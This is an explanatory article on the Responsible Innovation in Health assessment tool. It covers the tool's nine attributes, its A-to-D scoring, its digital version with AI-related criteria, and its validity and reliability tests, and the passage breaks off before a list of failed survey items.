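# The Responsible Innovation in Health (RIH) assessment tool

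## What the tool measures and where it came from

The Responsible Innovation in Health (RIH) assessment tool is used to grade how responsible a health technology is. Responsibility here covers the importance of the health need, the effect on inequality, the demands on the health system, cost, environmental harm and the conduct of the organisation behind the technology. Pascale Lehoux, Hudson Silva and colleagues at the Université de Montréal published the tool in 2020. Raters collect evidence on a technology and check the technology against a few yes-or-no screening criteria. They then grade nine attributes from A (a high degree of responsibility) to D (no particular signs of it) and convert the grades into an overall score. In 2023 the team published a version for digital technologies, with or without AI.

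Health systems already evaluate new technologies through health technology assessment (HTA), a formal procedure that informs decisions on funding or adoption. In *Introducing responsible innovation in health*, the Montréal team of Silva, Lehoux and colleagues (2018) criticized the timing of this work, because analysts typically study cost-effectiveness and budget impact once a product is fully developed and ready for the market. Safety regulation and professional codes of conduct also come into play late, when developers can hardly modify the product.

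In *Fostering Responsible Innovation in Health*, the paper that presented the finished tool, Silva, Lefebvre and colleagues (2020) distinguish "downstream" from "upstream" criteria. Downstream criteria concern what happens once a technology is in wide use, while upstream criteria concern what determines its purpose, functions and cost before it reaches a health system. They focused on multi-criteria decision analysis, a method in which decision-makers score options against a list of criteria, and which in healthcare relies mostly on downstream criteria. They attributed upstream problems to the combination of for-profit business models and venture capital, which tends to produce technologies that add little value and that health systems can hardly afford. A committee that assesses such a product only at the point of purchase can reject it but can't redesign it.

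### Responsible research and innovation

The team started from responsible research and innovation (RRI), a field of scholarship and policy aimed at aligning science and technology with society's values while the work is still under way. Its forerunners include the research programmes on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics that began in the early 1990s. RRI grew rapidly from around 2009, and the European Union wrote it into Horizon 2020, its research funding programme for 2014 to 2020. The user guide from In Fieri, the Montréal research programme behind the tool, lists four requirements from this literature: including diverse stakeholders, anticipating risks and unintended consequences, reflecting on the norms and values underlying an innovation, and responding to unforeseen changes.

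RRI scholars disagree about what should be responsible. Some take a product approach, in which people agree on shared norms and then define the characteristics a technology ought to have. Most of the literature takes a process approach, in which developers follow procedural rules such as openness and inclusion throughout. Silva and colleagues wanted both, but argued that even together they leave out the organisation that runs the process and sells the product.

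Silva and colleagues had some evidence that RRI neglected this commercial side. In one mapping of the field, only 10% of the people involved in RRI had a business affiliation, and about 8% of the participants at a large RRI conference in Brussels in 2016 came from industry. Two critics of RRI, Blok and Lemmens, had also argued that it assumes a symmetry between the parties that rarely exists. In practice, an investor, an engineer and a patient have conflicting agendas and unequal power and information. Silva and colleagues accepted this criticism and gave it as part of their reason for assessing business models.

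### What the 2018 framework added

The team created the RIH framework by adapting RRI to healthcare. The framework defines responsible innovation as a joint effort by everyone who designs, finances, produces, distributes, uses or discards a solution to a health system's needs, under agreed ethical, economic, social and environmental requirements. "Solution" is deliberately broad and includes drugs, devices, and measures that act on education, employment or the physical environment, since these determine health too.

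Much of the tool's content comes from outside RRI. The concern with health equity comes from public health, the preference for local care from health services research, and the interest in business models from the study of social enterprises. The standard example of such an enterprise is the Aravind Eye Hospital in southern India, which provides a large share of its examinations and surgery to people on low incomes and remains economically viable. Silva and colleagues suggest that hybrid organisations, which combine a social mission with a working revenue model, may be better placed to support responsible innovation than ordinary companies or charities. Ordinary companies face pressure for fast growth and high returns, while charities struggle to sustain themselves.

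The choice of domains is open to dispute. Gender is the obvious example, since it is a central theme in RRI but has no attribute of its own in RIH. The 2018 paper argues that gender bears on several attributes: whose needs count as a priority, who is expected to provide unpaid care, and who has a say in development. It makes the same argument for ethnicity and socioeconomic status. This keeps the list short, but raters have to remember to look for gender under headings that do not mention it.

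In *Who is Responsible for Responsible Innovation?*, Stahl (2019), who was outside the team, raised a different doubt. Stahl described RIH as the ideas of RRI applied to the health sector, and asked whether and how anyone can steer it across whole healthcare systems. The framework gives funders, investors and policymakers a common list of what to look for, but it doesn't settle Stahl's question or specify who should act on the list.

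### The nine attributes

The framework has five value domains, which the tool divides into nine attributes. The table gives the definitions and the two ends of each scale from the 2020 tool. "ELSIs" stands for ethical, legal and social issues.

| Value domain | Attribute | What raters assess | Lowest grade (D) | Highest grade (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population health | Health relevance | Importance of the health need within the burden of disease in the users' region | Need ranks in the bottom quarter of causes or risk factors | Need ranks in the top quarter |
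| Population health | ELSIs | Means of mitigating the issues the technology raises | Means for none of the applicable issues | Means for nearly all of them |
| Population health | Health inequalities | Effect on avoidable health differences between social groups | Increases them | Reduces them |
| Health system | Inclusiveness | Stakeholder engagement in design, development and pilot stages | No engagement | Diverse, relevant stakeholders; a formal method; an explanation of how their input entered the design |
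| Health system | Responsiveness | Ability to address a challenge facing the health system | No specific system-level challenge | A challenge of documented high importance in the region |
| Health system | Level and intensity of care | How far care moves to the least specialised setting that is safe and effective | Providers at the most specialised level | Patient, informal caregiver or provider outside a clinical setting |
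| Economic | Frugality | Greater value to more people with fewer resources | None of three characteristics | All three |
| Organisational | Business model | The organisation's propensity to provide more value to users, purchasers and society | None of five characteristics | Three or more |
| Environmental | Eco-responsibility | Reduction of environmental harm over the lifecycle | No key lifecycle stage | Three or more key stages |

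A product's health relevance grade depends heavily on where it is used. Raters can use the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the years of healthy life lost to each disease and risk factor. Bladder, kidney and prostate cancers are a large burden in high-income countries, while HIV and tuberculosis are a large burden in developing ones. The scale fits less well with another idea in the 2018 paper, that innovations for rare or neglected diseases can be responsible because companies avoid small or poor markets. If raters consider only burden, a treatment for a rare disease gets a grade near the bottom of the scale.

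For ELSIs, the grade depends on how many of the issues people have found ways to address. A monitoring device whose default settings intrude on privacy can still do well if its makers have addressed that and the other issues that apply. Health inequalities are differences in health outcomes across groups, which technologies can worsen or reduce. Silva and colleagues cite the spirometer, an instrument for measuring lung function, which had a racial bias against Black people built into it.

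Among the health system attributes, responsiveness is mainly about whether a technology helps with a recognised problem of the health system, such as poor access, staff shortages or weak coordination. In RRI, the same word means reacting to new knowledge and changing circumstances. To get the top grade for inclusiveness, developers must explain what they did with the input they received; holding a few consultations is not enough. The third attribute, level and intensity of care, follows the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that the most decentralised part of the system that can provide a service effectively and safely should do so.

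The characteristics of frugality are affordability, a focus on core functions and ease of use, and a level of performance suited to the purpose and the place. Under business model, raters look for a social, not-for-profit or environmental mission; an innovation that others may freely use or exploit; a redistributive pricing scheme; employees with particular needs; or compliance with social responsibility programmes. Eco-responsibility covers five lifecycle stages, which are raw materials, manufacturing, distribution, use and disposal. Three out of five are enough for an A on either business model or eco-responsibility, so a company can get an A for eco-responsibility without doing anything about disposal, for example.

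In both papers, the team used a menstrual cup as an example of how the attributes work together. A social enterprise distributes the cup free of charge to young women in developing countries, through local partners and a "buy one, give one" model. The cup costs more at first than disposable products but lasts up to ten years, which makes it about 95% cheaper in the long run. A woman may use up to 12,000 disposable items in her lifetime, and the cup replaces some of them. Where sanitary products are scarce or expensive, it can also reduce stigma and absence from school or work. In the 2020 study, the cup received an A for health inequalities, responsiveness, level of care, frugality and eco-responsibility, and a B for the other four attributes.

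3D-printed prostheses received more uneven grades. The 2018 paper describes a global community of volunteers who print hands and arms free of charge from open-source designs. In 2020, Silva and colleagues graded a set of tools for scanning, designing and printing upper-limb prostheses for children. The set earned an A for health relevance, health inequalities, responsiveness and level of care, a B for its business model, and a C for ELSIs, inclusiveness, frugality and eco-responsibility. The C for frugality is surprising because the 2018 paper names 3D-printed prostheses among its examples of frugal innovation. Raters grade a particular product from a particular maker, so its grade can differ from the reputation of its product type.

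### The premises behind a grade

Responsibility in this framework is a matter of degree. Raters record how many features of responsibility the evidence supports and how strongly it supports them.

The degree also depends on the place of use, so a grade means little unless that place is named. Silva and colleagues require raters to consider the area's infrastructure, staff, laws, access to care and cultural barriers. The area may be a city, a region or a country. A hand-powered nebuliser, which turns medicine into a mist for patients to inhale, is clearly valuable in a remote community without electricity, but less so in a hospital with reliable power.

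The tool grades a technology mainly on what it does for a population and for the health system that has to serve everyone, though the team accepts that greatly helping one patient is also valuable. Putting collective needs ahead of individual benefit is a normative choice, and someone who thinks medicine should focus on the individual patient will disagree with some of the grades.

A low grade does not mean that an innovation is irresponsible. Silva and colleagues state that innovations with no particular signs of responsibility "are not to be considered 'irresponsible.'" An implantable defibrillator in their sample, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, got a D for level of care because it depends on highly specialised care. Raters use the screening criteria to identify irresponsibility, and they stop the assessment if, for instance, a technology has no proof of safety and effectiveness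 or its maker engages in harmful corporate conduct.

The health inequalities scale does not quite fit this rule, because its lowest grade, D, means that the technology increases inequalities, which is a harm rather than an absence of good signs. A D there is therefore more serious than a D for frugality, for example.

The aim of acting early is also in tension with the conditions for using the tool. Raters should apply it when a technology can be made available to its intended users and studies of its safety and effectiveness are likely to exist. The nebuliser, one of three showcase examples in the 2018 paper, was not yet on the market, so it would have failed the tool's screening at that point. The authors respond that "early" means early enough to change the product, the way it is developed or the organisation. They add that developers can use the attributes as guidance before there is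 enough evidence for a score. That seems reasonable, but it means the list of attributes can be used earlier in development than the score.

### From an inventory to a digital version

The team worked on the tool and the framework at the same time. While reviewing the RRI literature, they also searched social media, specialised directories and websites for existing innovations that might qualify as responsible. *Advancing health equity and sustainability* (Silva and Lehoux, 2020) reports that the resulting inventory contained 105 innovations. The team used these cases to work out which dimensions the framework needed.

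Nearly three quarters of the 105 innovations in the inventory came from the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom, but their intended users were mostly elsewhere, according to *The Unexplored Contribution of Responsible Innovation in Health to Sustainable Development Goals* (Lehoux, Silva and colleagues, 2018). Africa accounted for 22.6% of the target regions and South Asia for 17.7%, compared with 5.6% for North America and 3.2% for Europe. The paper links 87% of the innovations to the United Nations goal of reducing inequalities, but only one to climate action.

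These figures are relevant to how widely the framework applies. The team picked cases that already looked promising, using preliminary criteria such as novelty, health relevance and subsidiarity, then used those cases to define responsibility, so it is not surprising if simple, affordable devices for poor regions do well under the framework. The pattern of makers in rich countries and users in poor ones also lends some support to a concern that Silva and colleagues quote from other scholars, that exporting RRI to developing countries risks "intellectual neo-colonisation". Silva and colleagues conceded that the framework may not adapt easily to every country, but replied that when developing it they had in mind regions where established technologies are unaffordable or unusable.

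In 2017, before the framework was published, the team asked international experts to review the draft criteria, attributes and scales in a Delphi study, a survey repeated in rounds, with feedback between them. *Developing a tool to assess responsibility in health innovation* (Silva, Lehoux and Hagemeister, 2018) reported the results, which the team also used to revise the framework. A test of agreement between two raters followed in early 2019, and the finished tool came out online in March 2020.

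Two years later, in 2022, Lehoux, Rivard and Silva published *Responsible Innovation in Health*, a book for practitioners. Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsible innovation, described the book's purpose in a review as enabling innovators to "do" responsibility rather than telling them to "be" responsible. The book keeps the nine attributes and adds aids for designing with them.

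By then the team was adapting the tool to digital health. The original attributes did not cover issues such as data management, and hospitals were facing a stream of new applications from unfamiliar companies. Obvia's *Adapting the Responsible Innovation in Health (RIH) tool*, the project's public description, describes the aim as helping clinicians and managers identify reliable applications and decide whether to work with new companies.

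The team began by examining the many existing guides to responsible digital technology. For *Tools to foster responsibility in digital solutions*, Lehoux, Rivard and colleagues (2023) searched nine databases for practical tools published between 2015 and 2021 and found 56, of which 19 were specific to health and 37 were generic. The tools covered 40 different principles, with little agreement on which ones matter. Only 10 principles appeared in at least half of the health-specific tools, and 19 in at least half of the generic ones. Depending on the group of tools, the share that included a given principle ranged from 83.8% for transparency to zero for environmental sustainability.

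The methods behind these tools were weaker still. *A Comprehensive, Valid, and Reliable Tool to Assess the Degree of Responsibility* (Lehoux, Rocha de Oliveira and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the digital version, reports that 82% of the 56 tools did not define how they were developed. The other 18% had used workshops, consultations or similar engagement, and none reported how their quality was assessed. The team that found this gap was developing its own tool to fill it, and a tool with no published method may still have had one. But clinicians choosing among the tools can only go by what the makers disclose, which gave little reason to trust one over another.

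The team therefore repeated the literature review, expert survey and two-rater test it had done for the original. The digital version keeps the A to D grades and the five value domains, and adds attributes on topics such as human agency, interoperability and data governance.

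## Scoring a health technology step by step

Raters work in three steps, which the Montréal team calls screening, assessment and rating. Under In Fieri's user guide, they first decide whether an innovation could count as responsible, and then how responsible it is. The original 2020 version of the tool has simpler rules than the later one, and anyone can check its scores by hand.

### Gathering the evidence

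Silva and colleagues expect raters to be researchers. A rater should have formal training in an applied discipline related to health and social care, experience in an interdisciplinary research team, and access to bibliographic databases. Investors, funders and developers may use the results, but most would need a researcher to produce them. Each assessment requires at least two raters.

The raters need to decide early which region they are grading for, since several grades depend on it. They then search for material on every criterion and attribute. In the 2020 study, two raters divided the searching, copied relevant excerpts into a spreadsheet, and wrote "information not available" where they found nothing. A third team member checked that the excerpts were clear and relevant.

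Raters also record what type of source each grade relies on:

- Low quality (1 point): technical documentation from the organisation that makes the technology.
- Moderate quality (2 points): reports by governments, regulators, certification bodies, multilateral organisations such as the World Health Organization, or independent not-for-profit monitors.
- High quality (3 points): peer-reviewed articles and systematic reviews, including HTA reports.

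If several types of source support a grade, only the best one counts. The points depend on how objective each type of source tends to be, so a weak study in a peer-reviewed journal would still earn 3 points.

### Screening

The tool has two inclusion criteria and two exclusion criteria, all yes-or-no questions. To be included, a technology must safely and effectively address at least one determinant of health, inside or outside the health system. It must also be innovative, but a new way of producing, distributing or delivering something familiar is enough.

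Silva and colleagues call applying the safety and effectiveness requirement a delicate task, because few studies may exist by the time raters use the tool, especially for products that don't need regulatory approval. They left the explanation of what level of evidence is enough to the user guide.

Raters exclude a technology if it is not available as a ready-to-use product, process or system in the region where its intended users live. They also exclude it if the organisation behind it engages, or has engaged, in "corporate social irresponsibility", which means actions, legal or illegal, that can harm people, animals or the environment. The evidence must come from legitimate public statements, for example by a regulator or an independent group that monitors labour rights. This protects companies from rumours, but a young company may pass because nobody has looked into it yet.

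All 25 innovations in the 2020 study met the inclusion criteria, but three failed on availability and three on corporate conduct. In ordinary use, those six would not have been assessed further.

### Grading and deliberation

Each rater now grades the nine attributes independently, using the same file of evidence. For each attribute, the rater chooses the description on the four-level scale that matches the evidence. The top grade for inclusiveness requires a formal method of engagement. Surveys and round tables both qualify, according to The Conversation's *Responsibility-washing is as bad for health innovation as greenwashing is for sustainability*.

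If raters find no information on an attribute, they leave it blank, which does not lower the score as a D would. It can be hard to tell which applies. If a company publishes nothing about consulting patients, for example, it may have consulted nobody, which would be a D for inclusiveness, or it may have held consultations without writing about them, which would leave the attribute blank.

The raters then meet and try to agree on every criterion and attribute. The 2020 paper gives little guidance on resolving disagreements, and lists the handling of ambiguous or controversial evidence as a subject for further research. The 2023 paper on the digital version, *A Comprehensive, Valid, and Reliable Tool to Assess the Degree of Responsibility*, recommends that a team of two to five raters look for errors and misunderstandings behind each disagreement. The agreed result must fit the evidence and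 the wording of the scale, and should not be "forced" or "averaged". Averaging would make little sense on the original scale, because no grade is worth 3 points, the midpoint between a B and a C.

### Calculating the score

In the original tool an A is worth 5 points, a B 4, a C 2 and a D 1. The overall score is the mean:

Overall score = total points ÷ number of documented attributes

The score falls into one of four bands. The last column of the table converts each band into total points for a technology with all nine attributes documented. That column is not part of the published tool.

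| Overall score | Published description | Total points out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1–5.0 | Almost all RIH features are present | 37–45 |
| 3.1–4.0 | Many RIH features are present | 28–36 |
| 2.1–3.0 | Few RIH features are present | 19–27 |
| 1.0–2.0 | Almost no RIH features are present | 9–18 |

Because no grade is worth 3 points, dropping from B to C lowers the score twice as much as dropping from A to B. The gap also means that a technology with nine Cs, each standing for a low degree of responsibility, scores 2.0 and falls in the same band as one with nine Ds. A technology needs at least one A or B to reach the next band up.

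Silva and colleagues treat the score as meaningful only if raters have documented at least seven of the nine attributes and the mean quality of their sources is at least 2 out of 3. A score that fails either condition should not inform a decision.

The evidence condition also uses a mean, so good sources for some attributes can make up for poor ones for others. If five attributes have peer-reviewed articles as sources and the other four have only the company's own documents, the mean is 19 ÷ 9 = 2.1. The score would count as meaningful even though almost half the grades relied on the company's own claims. A reader who cares about a particular attribute should therefore check its source.

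### Three published examples

Silva and colleagues published the full breakdown for three of their 25 innovations: the menstrual cup, the 3D-printed prosthesis and the implantable defibrillator.

| Attribute | Menstrual cup | 3D-printed prosthesis | Implantable defibrillator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health relevance | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| ELSIs | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Health inequalities | 5 | 5 | No information |
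| Inclusiveness | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Responsiveness | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Level and intensity of care | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Frugality | 5 | 2 | No information |
| Business model | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Eco-responsibility | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Calculation | 41 ÷ 9 | 32 ÷ 9 | 16 ÷ 7 |
| Overall score | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| RIH features present | Almost all | Many | Few |

The cup's score is easy to interpret because none of its grades is below a B. The prosthesis is more typical, because its mean of 3.6 hides a split between five high grades and four Cs. Someone deciding whether to fund the project would learn more from the Cs than from the mean, because they show where work remains.

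Silva and colleagues call the defibrillator's score meaningful because the device has seven documented attributes, the minimum required. They don't report the mean quality of the sources for any of the three examples, so readers can't tell from the article whether the defibrillator also met the evidence condition.

Silva and colleagues do not calculate how much the two missing grades could change the defibrillator's score, but the points they assign to each grade make it easy to work out. Two Ds would give 18 ÷ 9 = 2.0, which is in the lowest band, and two As would give 26 ÷ 9 = 2.9, which is in the same band as before. Any combination better than two Ds leaves the band unchanged, so the description "few RIH features" is fairly safe here, although the score could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.9.

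Leaving an attribute out has the same effect as giving it the average of the others. A company with good grades on other attributes can therefore withhold its environmental record without lowering its score, but might lower it by publishing a bad one. The seven-attribute minimum limits this, but two attributes can still be left out without penalty.

### Equal weights

Every attribute has the same weight in the mean, so value domains with more attributes count for more. Population health and health system value have three attributes each and together account for two thirds of the score. The other three domains, economic, organisational and environmental value, have one attribute each.

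Two hypothetical cases, not taken from the team's papers, show the consequences. A technology with eight As and a D for eco-responsibility scores 41 ÷ 9 = 4.6, the same as the menstrual cup. A reader who saw only the score would conclude that "almost all RIH features are present" in both, although the makers of the first had done nothing about environmental harm at any stage of its lifecycle. A technology with seven As and two Ds scores 37 ÷ 9 = 4.1, which is still in the top band.

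The number of attributes per domain makes a bigger difference when the weak grades are in the domains with only one attribute. A technology with an A for all six health attributes and a D for frugality, business model and eco-responsibility scores 33 ÷ 9 = 3.7, or "many" features. If raters averaged within each domain first and then across the five domains, it would score 13 ÷ 5 = 2.6, or "few". The three published examples are less sensitive to this change. They would score 4.6, 3.2 and 2.1, and all would stay in their bands.

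Silva and colleagues give two reasons for weighting the attributes equally. First, they argue that letting raters or decision-makers set the weights would have required strong evidence that some attributes matter more than others, and they found none in the literature they reviewed. Second, they think weights can play down trade-offs, which is one of the criticisms they cite of multi-criteria decision analysis, where users often set weights to reflect their preferences. With the RIH tool, raters must report every grade on a scorecard, so a D for eco-responsibility stays visible next to the eight As.

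The team acknowledges that the two health domains have extra influence and says this fits the need for equity and sustainability in health systems. This is a little hard to reconcile with the first argument, that the literature offers no basis for ranking the attributes. If that is so, it is not obvious why the literature should support a list that gives population health three times the weight of the environment. A defender could reply that the number of attributes reflects how many separate things there are to assess in each domain, and the team did revise the list to remove overlaps. Some overlap may remain, though, because giving a product away to poor users could improve its grades for health inequalities, frugality and business model.

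The second argument is stronger, but it supports the scorecard more than the overall score, because readers can see the trade-offs only in the nine grades.

### What the digital version adds

The digital version has five screening criteria and fourteen attributes. The points, bands and conditions above are from the original tool. To score a digital technology, raters need the digital tool, which is in the spreadsheet published with the 2023 paper.

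The digital version also has its own four premises. Two of them, the importance of the place of use and the priority of collective benefits, come from the original. The other two are that digital technologies affect the determinants of health and that they should tangibly improve current processes and means. The last premise suggests comparing a technology with existing practice, whereas Silva and colleagues did not design the original to assess an innovation against a standard option.

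To pass screening, a product must be an electronic system that relies on software, and possibly hardware, to generate, store or process data. Raters also look for public evidence, such as journal articles or regulators' reports, that it is effective and safe for human health. They exclude products that are not yet generally available.

A new exclusion criterion concerns the disclosure of key risks. Raters check whether the organisation

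- refrains from selling data related to its users;
- makes its cybersecurity, privacy and data protection measures explicit;
- clearly communicates, if the product uses AI, how it reduced potential biases in the training data.

The evidence here comes mostly from the developer's own terms and conditions and privacy policies. The team accepts that these sources are weaker, but hopes the criterion will push developers to make public commitments that others can hold them to. An early draft listed "AI relying on biased datasets" as a ground for exclusion. The published criterion instead covers what developers say they did about bias, which raters can check in public documents. It is also easier to satisfy, because a developer could describe its methods clearly and still have a biased product.

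Seven of the original attributes remain, some revised. The team split frugality and eco-responsibility into separate attributes for software and hardware, and added human agency, care-centric interoperability and data governance. The scales for the new and adapted software attributes describe concrete features raters can look for.

| Attribute | Features on the scale |
|---|---|
| Human agency | Clinicians and patients can understand the outputs; discuss them with staff or managers; act on their own goals without undue pressure; have their concerns acted on through an appeal, audit or similar process |
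| Care-centric interoperability | The product fits users' data management practices; runs on their existing digital infrastructure; lets data follow the patient or the practitioner's work; can evolve securely with that infrastructure |
| Data governance | An accountable data officer or committee; training for managers and employees; data protection based on standards or performance indicators; a reporting system open to audit |
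| Software frugality | Affordability; a focus on core functions that people with varied abilities can use; a good fit with the digital capacity of the place of use |
| Programming and software eco-responsibility | Computing techniques that substantially cut energy and development time; highly energy-efficient processors and computers; data centres with net-zero or better emissions |

Interoperability usually refers to whether systems can exchange data. "Care-centric" interoperability also covers the burden on the people who use those systems. A hospital application that exchanges data perfectly might still lose marks if nurses had to enter the same figures twice.

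The hardware attributes apply only if the equipment exists to support the digital product and the product cannot deliver its service without it. A finger sensor that records heart signals for a smartphone application meets both conditions, as do the components of a surgical robot. The smartphone does not, because people own it for other reasons. For hardware that qualifies, raters look at the same five lifecycle stages as in the original tool, paying attention to toxic materials, repairability and whether people can recycle or disassemble the device.

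### An example: AI retinal screening

The team tested the digital version on 25 technologies, including an AI system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina and can lead to blindness. The criteria and scales suggest what a rater would ask about such a product.

In screening, the rater would first check whether independent studies show that the system detects the disease safely and effectively, and whether clinics in the region can obtain it. The rater would then read the company's policies to see whether it sells data from patients' eye scans, whether it explains how it protects the images, and whether it describes the people whose images it used to train the AI and what it did if some groups were missing. If the company has published nothing on these points, the assessment stops, however accurate the system may be.

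For human agency, the rater would check whether clinicians can see why the system flagged an image and can overrule it, and whether patients have a way to dispute a result. Interoperability would depend partly on whether the result reaches the eye specialist without someone retyping it. For data governance, the rater would look for a named person or committee responsible for the images from collection to deletion.

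Software frugality depends on where the software is used. A system that needs a fast connection to a distant server may suit a city hospital, but software that processes images on a local device would fit a rural clinic better. The choice between remote and local processing may also affect software eco-responsibility. To score that attribute, the rater would ask how much energy the developers used to build the system and what kind of data centre stores the images.

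Under the hardware rule, the rater leaves the camera out of the assessment if the software works with general-purpose retinal cameras that clinics already own. If the company sells a camera made for this system, and the system cannot work without it, the rater grades the camera for frugality and eco-responsibility too.

The original attributes still apply. For instance, a rater would ask whether a nurse in a local clinic can run the test or it still takes a specialist, and whether the system reaches people who currently miss eye examinations. The answers may soon change, because developers update their software and larger companies often buy start-ups, so the team tells raters to repeat the assessment whenever the product or the organisation changes significantly.

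## Tests of validity and reliability

The tool is useful only if experts accept what it measures and raters can apply it consistently. The Montréal team has surveyed experts about both versions and measured how closely two raters agree. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether high-scoring technologies turn out better in practice, which anyone using a score as a forecast would need to know.

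### Expert review of the original tool

Silva and colleagues first collected opinions informally from ten experts in their research programme, who attended a full-day meeting in Montréal in October 2016, and from graduate students who tried early versions of the tool in their courses.

The formal test was a two-round Delphi study that Silva and colleagues published in 2018. They asked RRI scholars, biomedical engineers, bioethicists and HTA experts whether each part of the tool was applicable, important, clear and relevant. In their 2020 summary, Silva and Lehoux report more than 300 comments and consensus on the "great majority" of the parts. The summary does not give the panel's size or name the parts that did not reach consensus, so the extent of agreement is hard to judge.

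In their 2020 paper, Silva and colleagues say the Delphi study confirmed the tool's "face validity", a modest standard that means its content looks right to people who know the field. The panel had no separate group for investors or health managers, although the team expects them to use the results.

### How to read the agreement figures

Percent agreement is simple for a yes-or-no question. If two raters give the same answer for 24 of 25 products, they agree on 96%.

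For the A to D grades, the team used quadratic weights, which give partial credit when two raters' grades differ only slightly. With weights based on the tool's points, an A against a B would get 94% of full credit, a B against a C 75%, and an A against a D none. Two raters who split between A and B on half the products and matched on the rest would then have 97% agreement, so a figure above 90% doesn't mean that the raters gave the same grade to 90% of the products.

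Raters can also agree by luck. A chance-adjusted coefficient allows for this:

Coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is hard to estimate, especially when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose two raters screen 20 products. Both accept 18, and each rejects one that the other accepts, so they agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa, a widely used coefficient, puts chance agreement at 90.5% and gives a value of −0.05, which would mean the raters did worse than chance. Gwet's coefficient puts chance agreement at 9.5% and gives 0.89.

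Silva and colleagues chose Gwet's coefficient because it resists this paradox, but they acknowledge that it tends to give higher estimates than other coefficients. They described the results using the Landis-Koch scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect".

### The 2019 test of the original tool

In early 2019, Andrée-Anne Lefebvre and Robson Rocha de Oliveira, who co-wrote the paper, independently graded 25 innovations, including diagnostic tests, medical devices, digital products and mobile care units. The team favoured innovations that already showed some features of responsibility, and added three with no particular signs of it to test whether the tool could distinguish them from the others.

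The two raters agreed on every screening decision. For the overall score, they reached 97% agreement and a Gwet coefficient of 0.919 (95% confidence interval 0.864 to 0.973), which measures how consistently they placed innovations in the same one of four score bands. Their actual scores were also strongly correlated (0.909).

The table shows the results for each attribute. The last column gives the number of innovations at each grade after the raters met and resolved their disagreements.

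| Attribute | Innovations rated | Percent agreement | Gwet's coefficient | Final grades (A / B / C / D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health relevance | 25 | 100% | 1 | 21 / 1 / 1 / 2 |
| ELSIs | 22 | 92% | 0.812 | 1 / 4 / 16 / 1 |
| Health inequalities | 20 | 84% | 0.630 | 10 / 6 / 2 / 2 |
| Inclusiveness | 22 | 90% | 0.741 | 2 / 4 / 13 / 2 |
| Responsiveness | 22 | 93% | 0.903 | 18 / 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Level and intensity of care | 23 | 92% | 0.827 | 15 / 2 / 5 / 1 |
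| Frugality | 22 | 98% | 0.964 | 11 / 8 / 3 / 0 |
| Business model | 21 | 97% | 0.888 | 7 / 5 / 5 / 4 |
| Eco-responsibility | 12 | 94% | 0.855 | 3 / 1 / 7 / 0 |

Raters agreed least on health inequalities, and its confidence interval runs from 0.259 to 1. That range covers everything from "fair" to perfect agreement on the Landis-Koch scale, so the test gives little information about the attribute's reliability. Inclusiveness scored 0.741, with a narrower interval of 0.558 to 0.923. Rating these two attributes probably takes more judgment than rating health relevance, for which raters can look up burden-of-disease figures.

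Silva and colleagues responded that both attributes deserve particular attention in further research, and promised a user guide and a webinar. In Fieri's guide now includes a six-question survey about who uses the tool and what they think of it. The answers could help the team spot confusing instructions, but the team would need to test the tool with raters again to find out whether agreement has improved.

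Data on eco-responsibility were often missing. The raters graded only 12 innovations on it, and only 11 (44% of the sample) had a grade after the consensus meeting. Silva and colleagues attribute this to the limited literature on the environmental effects of health technologies. The coefficient of 0.855 is good, but it is based only on the minority of innovations with published information.

### High grades on weak evidence

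At least half of the graded innovations got an A for health relevance, health inequalities, responsiveness, level of care and frugality. Most got a C for ELSIs, inclusiveness and eco-responsibility. Silva and colleagues attribute the high grades to what responsible innovators try to do, such as reaching groups that existing products serve poorly, and the low grades to the obstacles they face. This is plausible, but the team picked most of the sample for its responsible features, which partly explains the high grades. The Cs are more informative because even these promising innovations mostly did poorly on consulting stakeholders and limiting environmental harm.

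The overall scores averaged 3.7 and ranged from 2.3 to 4.8. Six innovations fell in the top band, 13 in the second and six in the third. None fell in the lowest band, not even the three that the team had included because they lacked responsible features. However, Silva and colleagues report that the more traditional innovations scored lower, which is some evidence that the tool distinguishes them from responsible ones. More than three contrasting cases would make this evidence stronger.

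The quality of the evidence is a bigger problem. Although trained researchers did the searching, the sources for 16 of the 25 innovations fell below the tool's minimum average quality of 2 out of 3. Three innovations also had fewer than the required seven documented attributes. Under the team's rule, at most nine of the 25 scores were fit for use.

High agreement between raters does not solve this problem, because two people who read the same company brochure can easily give the same grade. Silva and colleagues call their rule "conservative and explicit" and point out that more information may become available over time. They also reply that developers can still use the attributes as guidance, but this supports using the tool as a checklist more than as a source of scores. The paper's conclusion that the tool is "applicable" to a wide range of innovations needs the same qualification.

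### The 2022 expert survey on the digital version

For the digital version, the team surveyed experts only about the new components, on the grounds that it had already validated the original ones. *A Comprehensive, Valid, and Reliable Tool to Assess the Degree of Responsibility* reports that the team sent 799 invitations, 755 of them to authors whose documents it had screened for its literature review. Only 26 experts (3.3%) completed the first round, and 14 completed the second. By comparison, *Health technology assessment framework for artificial intelligence based technologies*, a 2024 Delphi study, had a panel of 46.

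With so few replies, the panel may have consisted mainly of people who already liked the idea. The team acknowledges that it could not gather information about those who didn't take part, but says that the panel was large enough for this kind of study and that half of those invited to the second round completed it.

The panel's makeup is a further limitation. In the first round, 21 of the 26 experts worked in higher education and only one in a healthcare facility, although the team designed the digital version to support clinicians. Sixteen experts were from North America, seven from Europe, two from Oceania and one from Asia. None were from Africa or South America, a notable gap for a tool used to grade technologies by how well they suit the place of use.

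Experts rated each item from 1 to 5. The team cites its 2018 Delphi study for the consensus rule, which had three parts:

- at least 51% of the experts rated the item 4 or 5;
- the standard deviation was no more than 1.5;
- the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the ratings, was no more than 1.

Experts reached consensus on six of 22 items in the first round. The team then withdrew three items, revised others and added new ones, including the grading scales. In the second round, experts reached consensus on 16 of 20 items, bringing the total to 22 of 26, excluding the three withdrawn items.

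These are the four items that failed:

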